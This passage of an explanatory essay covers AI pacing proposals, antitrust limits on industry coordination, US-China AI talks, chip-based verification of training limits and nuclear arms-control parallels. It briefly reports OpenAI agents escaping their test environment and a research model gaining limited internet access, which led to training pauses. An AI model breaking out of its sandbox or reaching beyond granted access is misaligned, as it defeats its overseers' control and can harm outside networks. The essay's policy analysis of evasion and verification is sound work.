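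| A letter from the Justice Department saying it does not plan to sue | Makes a government case unlikely, but subscribers could still bring their own |
| An agreement that officials approve and supervise under the Defense Production Act | Gives companies a defence against antitrust claims, within the terms officials have approved |
| A new exemption passed by Congress | Could protect whatever talks or limits Congress chose to include |
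| A law that sets the pace itself | Removes the need for an agreement, since each company simply obeys the law |

The plaintiffs in *Buist* do not object to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. An exemption would be hard to get. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would give one to the most powerful companies in history, because they could use it to collude and stifle competition.

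The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, eleven days after the lawsuit. Amodei later wrote that it recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators for the whole industry. This was a change from the president's first reaction. But the Accord has no legal force, so a company that ignored it would face no penalty. After the 1940 oil case, it would also give little antitrust protection to companies that agreed on a common pace.

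In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The government could block training it judged too risky. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

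Such a wait would limit the speed of the process that worries Amodei most. Even if AI could design and train its successor in an afternoon, a 90-day wait would allow only about four such steps a year, and a 60-day wait about six. Compliance would also be fairly easy to check, because evaluators inside a company could see which model its researchers were using. Defining "much stronger" would be the hard part, since a company could take many small steps that each fell just below the threshold.

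Such a law would remove the antitrust problem and bind companies that had never wanted to slow down. It would not apply to companies in China, which is why the third of Amodei's original steps involved other governments.

### What one company can do alone

While he waited for legislation, Amodei announced restrictions that Anthropic would place on itself. It delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

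The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, about 6 per cent of the delay's length. A small effect is to be expected because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue and its competitors have not promised to match the delay.

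The estimate measures only how much time the world gains, but a delay can do more than that. If Anthropic's next model is one of the first that could cause a catastrophe, six more weeks of work on its security and alignment might matter a good deal, even if every competitor carried on as before. But that extra work would protect people only from Anthropic's own models.

OpenAI has also acted alone. Besides the pause after the July escape, it stopped training its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). These pauses followed specific failures, and a company has its own reasons to stop when its agents are breaking out of their test environment. The pauses are therefore little evidence of whether it would slow down to respect a common limit.

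Amodei hopes that good behaviour will spread through what he calls a *race to the top*. When new recruits have joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few have done this, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. This could well work for publishing risk reports or letting in evaluators, which attract staff and take little time. It seems less promising for delays, because when Anthropic waits six weeks, its competitors get six weeks to catch up and may well prefer to use that time.

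The race model suggests that a company acting alone can give up some of a clear lead for safety and still finish first, but that once the lead is gone, further caution lets another company win. Amodei acknowledges a related difficulty for Anthropic, which has more influence over other companies when it is ahead but also speeds up the whole field by staying ahead.

### Who should set the pace?

Many critics of the plan agree that AI companies are racing dangerously but object to who would be in charge of slowing them down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts Amodei's point that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and observes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. Nick Rowley, the subscribers' lead lawyer, says AI "could kill us all" if private agreements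 between profit-making companies control its safety.

Karpf's point about the lead is serious. If every company slows down by the same amount, whoever is in front stays there for longer. Amodei himself says an advantage of coordinated pacing is that companies could do safety work without losing their commercial position. A company in third place might reasonably object that it doesn't want to keep its position. Countries without transmitters made much the same complaint about allocating radio spectrum first come, first served.

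The November proposals address part of the objection, because Congress would write the rules and the government would decide which training to block. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had a different complaint and called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes an industry that gets regulators to serve its own interests, often by demanding rules that small competitors cannot afford to follow. Trump had made almost the opposite complaint in September, when he wondered why the companies would ask for regulation that could bankrupt them.

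Some of the proposals fit Sacks's description better than others. Risk assessments and audits cost roughly the same for a large company as for a small one, so they burden the small one more. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring audits only for the most capable systems. A wait before using a much stronger model affects only companies that have such a model. Amodei had written in his first essay that people accused Anthropic of regulatory capture whenever it supported regulation. Nearly any company that asks for rules can face this accusation, so it doesn't settle whether a particular rule is good. The sincerity of the person proposing the rule doesn't settle that either.

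Past attempts at self-regulation suggest that it may work better when backed by a government regulator. Askell and colleagues compare Responsible Care, a voluntary safety programme in the American chemical industry, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants and helps their operators learn from one another. Researchers generally regard the nuclear institute as more successful, possibly because it has an agreement with the government's nuclear regulator, which can monitor it and impose penalties. Nuclear operators also know that one bad accident could close all their plants. AI companies could be in a similar position after a serious incident, but so far no regulator can fine them for failing an evaluator's inspection.

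### What is in place and what is missing

The frontier companies meet some of the conditions under which villagers and states have managed to govern themselves. By December 2026 the position was roughly this:

| Condition | Is it met? |
|---|---|
| Everyone could gain from a common rule | Probably, if a disaster at one company would harm them all and coming first is a real advantage |
| There are few parties | Yes among the leading American companies, but competitors abroad are outside the discussion |
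| They know they share the concern | Yes, since the statements of July and September |
| They agree on a specific limit | No. Anthropic has chosen waiting periods for itself, and nobody has adopted a common one |
| Outsiders can check compliance | In part. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators |
| Breaking the rule brings a penalty | No |
| The law allows them to organise | Doubtful while *Buist* is undecided and Congress has passed no exemption |
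| They expect to deal with one another for a long time | Uncertain, because AI that improves itself could decide the race quickly |

Ostrom found that where a commons lasted, governments had usually respected users' right to make their own rules. It was easy to assume that the villages on the lake had this right, but getting it may be the first obstacle for AI companies. Governments would have good reason to refuse, because a bad agreement would harm customers, who would have no say in it.

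How much the companies need common rules therefore depends on what the rules cover. A company can let in evaluators, publish its risk assessments and fix its own security without waiting for anyone, and Anthropic has started to do so. Limiting the speed of the whole frontier is different, because a company that slows down alone loses its position and, by the AI Futures Project's estimate, gives the world a few extra days. A single act of Congress could supply the specific limit, the penalty and the legal permission that are now missing. But it could not change how soon the race might end, so a law that took two years to pass might come too late.

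## Can rival governments agree on limits to advanced AI?

An act of Congress could slow every American AI company at once, but it would not bind companies in China. Limits that cover both countries would need both governments to agree, and each wants to lead the field. By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other about accidents, but they had not announced any limits on its development.

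### Two accounts of one agreement

On 24 September, China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held a first dialogue on AI during their latest trade talks, according to Qin (2026), in *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. (American and Chinese officials had also met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks.) Xi Jinping was then on a state visit to Washington, and when it ended each government published its own account of the results. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

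| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Purpose** | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| **Next exchange** | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| **Accidents** | A communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents |

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the United States and China had agreed to use "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for all AI. The Chinese government and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) kept to "AI". More importantly, Berkowitz points out that nobody has explained which incidents are serious enough for the U.S.-China channel, or what each side must tell the other. It is therefore unclear whether the United States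 would have had to warn China about the OpenAI agents that escaped in July.

Setting up a hotline between rival governments is a coordination problem, but getting them to use it is harder. If a Chinese model broke out of its test environment, a warning would help Americans protect their networks, but it would also reveal what the model could do and how badly its makers had lost control. 玉渊谭天, a commentary account run by China's state broadcaster, took up this problem in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It wanted the November round of US-China AI talks to define what counts as a major risk, then settle which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if one side doesn't.

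By early December, no public report of a separate November round had appeared. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Five days later, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described the next round as due that month, in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). The governments seem to have missed their November date, unless the leaders' conversation counts as the round.

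The two sides also described the Shenzhen meeting differently. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what the minimum would be (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese state news agency's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (edited by Xiong, 2026), includes Xi's request that AI always remain under human control but no mention of a military agreement. China could easily disregard an agreement that only the American side has announced.

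These results are modest but may still be useful. The September summit also produced a plan for a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes a Beijing analyst who saw such working-level contacts as an effort to make stability more durable. Abiri calls the incident channel a good first step. But it operates only after something has gone wrong, so he thinks the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

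### A compact, a panel and three bills

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to his office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026). He wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to negotiate what he calls a Manchester Compact.

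In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military AI. The United States voted against the panel's members when the Assembly appointed them in February 2026.

In Washington, members of Congress have put forward three main proposals on frontier AI, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in what else they would require:

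| Measure | What it would do | Legal force in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and channel | Exchange views and report incidents | A political promise, with no announced penalty for breaking it |
| Manchester Compact | Set principles on human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use | None; it is a proposal |
| UN panel and dialogue | Assess the evidence and discuss it | They exist, but cannot bind any state |
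| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Set up the regulator without binding federal safety standards | None; it is a bill |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Require approval before an advanced model's release | None; it is a bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow | None; it is a discussion draft, and most measures would start 18 months after it passed |

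A strict American law could help diplomats negotiate with China. They would have something to offer in exchange for similar Chinese rules, and they would have inspectors who already knew how to apply such rules. Congress can also pass a law by simple majorities, whereas a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate.

### The lead and the danger

The United States and China are competing for advanced chips and for first place in AI, both of which are scarce. Chips are scarce in China partly because the United States restricts its access to them. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened those restrictions again, extending them to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Owners of chips can easily keep others from using them, so chips are not a common-pool resource like the fish in the lake. First place in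 AI is a positional good, so no treaty can give it to both countries.

The danger, however, is shared. The harm from an AI system that escapes its makers' control, or helps a terrorist design a virus, will not be confined to one country. Each country that rushes to develop AI adds to the risk for the other, much as each extra fishing boat reduces the neighbours' catch. Knowledge of how to prevent such harm is a public good, since an American laboratory loses nothing when a Chinese one copies its safety test.

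This helps explain why the governments have so far managed to cooperate on warnings and testing methods. These concern the danger, so both countries can gain without either giving up its position. A limit on the speed of development would also affect the lead, because either the country in front would have to give up part of its advantage or the country behind would have to accept staying behind.

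### Why chips can be counted

Any limit would also need *verification*, a way for each side to check that the other is complying. Anyone can copy software in minutes and hide it on a drive, so most proposals begin with hardware. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. Nearly all of those chips come from TSMC in Taiwan, which depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

Training a leading model takes so many of these chips that the building is hard to hide. Outside researchers estimate that the largest training runs of 2025 took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ a second, and in practice achieves perhaps 40 per cent of that. To finish in 90 days, a company would need

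5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 160,000 chips.

At about 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw around 225 megawatts, as much as 190,000 average American homes. A satellite image can show a site like that, but not what its owners are using it for.

Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check whether developers are keeping to limits on AI training in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally record a snapshot of the model they were working on, in a form that does not reveal the model itself, and the developer would keep a log of how it trained each model. Inspectors would then read the records of a sample of chips and repeat parts of the training to confirm that the log was true. If one registered chip in a hundred had worked on a forbidden run, and its record showed this, checking 300 chips at random would have a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰)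 of finding at least one of them.

Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent kinds of check. One relies on security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for instance by protecting whistleblowers. A government trying to cheat would have to get past all six. But the researchers warn that some of this technology still has to be built or tested against serious attacks. A government that signed a treaty in 2026 could count buildings and chips, while much of the equipment for checking what the chips were doing would have to come later.

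### How a state could cheat

The simplest way to evade Shavit's sampling is to use chips that are not on the list. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That is close to the number in the calculation above, though smugglers deliver chips in small lots to many buyers.

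China also makes its own chips. Bessent observed in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they could legally buy, as they tried to build a domestic supply. He thought they were many years behind. American export controls slow China down, but they also encourage it to develop a supply chain whose output foreigners cannot count. To count those chips, inspectors would need access to Chinese factories, which Beijing would be less willing to grant while Washington was trying to hold those factories back.

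Better training methods also make hidden projects easier. Researchers at the forecasting institute Epoch AI and their colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months. If this continued for three years, about 7,000 chips could do the work of the 160,000, and they would fit in an ordinary data centre. A treaty that fixed the limit on computing would therefore allow more capable models each year, while lowering it over time would restrict more and more businesses that had nothing to do with the most advanced AI.

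Inspectors would also struggle to tell what the chips are doing. A company can divide a training run among distant sites, although this usually makes it slower. The same chips can also both train models and run them for customers. Developers increasingly train models by having them attempt tasks and rewarding the successes, so much of the work looks like ordinary use. An inspector could distinguish training from ordinary use by examining the model, but few governments would give a foreigner enough access to steal it.

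### The plan that failed in 1946

Governments faced the same questions about atomic bombs when only one country had them. In March 1946 an American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal concluded that inspections alone would fail. A plant that prepares uranium for power stations can also prepare it for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess what its owners intended. The committee proposed that an international authority run all the dangerous mines and plants. If a country then opened its own mine or plant, that would be a warning to the others, whatever reason the country gave.

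President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch added that states which broke the rules must be punished, and that no member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs to come first. In December a UN commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not get through the Security Council without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

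Either order would have left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have disarmed before they could check on anyone else. Two states in this position may do better by trading small steps, so that neither gains much by stopping halfway.

But a better schedule might not have saved the plan, because the Soviet Union expected to have a bomb within a few years even if it signed nothing. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe draw lessons for AI from the episode in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), and argue that even broad support for radical schemes of control can be fragile or cynical. If China expects to catch up in AI, it may see a freeze much as Stalin saw Baruch's plan.

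### What inspectors achieved

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the five states that had already tested nuclear bombs could keep them but promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire any, and in return could use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote much of the treaty together. They were still enemies, but neither wanted a dozen more countries to have the bomb.

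Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency use definite quantities to check that members do not divert nuclear material. For example, they treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and aim to notice within a month if that much goes missing in a form nearly ready to use.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. More than sixty years later there are nine. Some of the credit belongs to alliances, since countries such as West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection. The inspections have also failed badly at times. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared sites, and governments learned its full extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. They responded with stronger inspection rules. In 1992 inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's plutonium records, but detecting the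 cheating did not stop North Korea, which left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Advanced AI depends on chips that are hard to make, much as nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium or plutonium. Both the chips and the nuclear materials have peaceful uses that countries will not give up. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that Washington and Beijing might agree to keep certain capabilities from terrorists and smaller states long before they agree to restrain themselves.

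Advanced AI differs from nuclear weapons in several ways. Physics sets a minimum amount of material for a bomb, but the computing needed to train an AI of a given ability keeps falling. Unlike plutonium, a trained model can be copied and sent electronically, and the thief needs none of the chips that trained it. Instruments around the world can detect a nuclear test, while a successful training run may leave no sign outside the building. Private companies also develop most advanced AI and sell it to the public, so a limit would affect far more people than limits on enrichment plants did. One difference favours agreement. Unlike a bomb, an AI could choose its own targets, and one that its makers cannot control may harm them first, which gives even a ruthless government a reason to be careful.

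### What happens without a deal?

Whether a limit would be a mutual gain depends on the baseline, and here governments and their advisers are far apart. Suppose a state values finishing first in AI at 100, finishing second at 20, and a disaster at 0. If it races, it has a chance *w* of finishing first, and the race ends in disaster for everyone with probability *p*. Racing is then worth

(1 − *p*)(100*w* + 20(1 − *w*)).

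If the two states agree, they advance together, which is worth 60 to each but carries a 5 per cent risk of disaster. The agreement therefore has an expected value of 57 to each.

| Chance of finishing first | Risk of disaster in a race | Value of racing | Does the state prefer the agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 54 | Yes |
| 20% | 10% | 32.4 | Yes |
| 80% | 10% | 75.6 | No |
| 80% | 40% | 50.4 | Yes |

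A state with an 80 per cent chance of finishing first prefers the equal agreement only if it puts the risk of disaster above 32 per cent. At a risk of 10 per cent, the leader expects 75.6 from a race and its rival expects 32.4, a total of 108. An agreement is worth 114 in total, so both could still gain from an unequal one that shares the extra 6 and lets the leader keep most of its lead. But if each state believes that it has the 80 per cent chance, together they will demand more than 151, which exceeds the 114 available.

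The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, thinks the risk of disaster is so high that finishing first is worth almost nothing. At a 90 per cent risk, racing is worth only 8.4 even to the favourite. In 2025 its researchers published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They use "superintelligence" to mean AI that far surpasses humans, whereas Trump uses it to mean AI in general. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of outside researchers' estimate for GPT-4, a 2023 model. Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s would have to be in a monitored site. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach the training limit, so a hidden cluster of that size could do little.

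The draft would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. This may be its weakest part, because inspectors cannot count ideas, and researchers can develop good ones without a data centre. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent would also object that a long halt gives up new medicines and other benefits to avoid a danger that careful testing might reduce.

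In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that if a state came close to dominating the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage its efforts, first with cyberattacks and perhaps eventually with missile strikes on its data centres. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading powers. On this view, no state can win by racing, so states can restrain one another without a treaty. The three villages might likewise hold back from adding boats if each could sink any extra boat a neighbour launched.

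Deterrence works only if a state can see a rival's project in time and can stop it without starting a war. A nuclear attack is obvious, but nobody knows which training run would give a country a decisive lead, so a government might strike too early or wait too long. A government that thinks its rivals are watching for large sites also has a reason to hide its work. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend making data centres more transparent and agreeing on which forms of sabotage are less serious. Those measures need some cooperation and would also help treaty inspectors.

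Amodei wants both talks with China and continued export controls. He considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable, although he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He thinks the worst likely baseline is that democracies slow down alone and an authoritarian state builds advanced AI first. Keeping chips from China gives the United States a longer lead, and it could use some of that time to work on safety. In the example, this corresponds to the unequal agreement, which leaves the leader ahead.

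China may well reject those terms. When asked about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, its foreign ministry objected to closed, exclusive groups (Zeng, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). The controls also make a threat to cut off chips a weak penalty, because China already cannot buy them, whereas the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions worked on countries that were still trading. Amodei could answer that Washington would have a valuable bargaining offer in relaxing the controls, but it could not make that offer and also promise to keep them in place.

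Trump has at times opposed any new limit. Before the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). He named the Justice Department as America's guardrail. In Shenzhen he again opposed global rules that might hold the technology back, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump's position makes sense if the United States is likely to win and existing law can deal with the harm, but prosecutors act after the damage is done and have no power over a laboratory in China. On the same day, Trump also supported minimum guardrails, which suggests that he may allow exceptions.

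Better evidence could bring some of these estimates closer together. If American and Chinese scientists ran the same tests on their own models and found the same dangerous behaviour, both governments would have reason to raise their estimate of *p*. Their estimates of *w* will be harder to reconcile, because each side keeps its best models secret and has little reason to admit it is behind.
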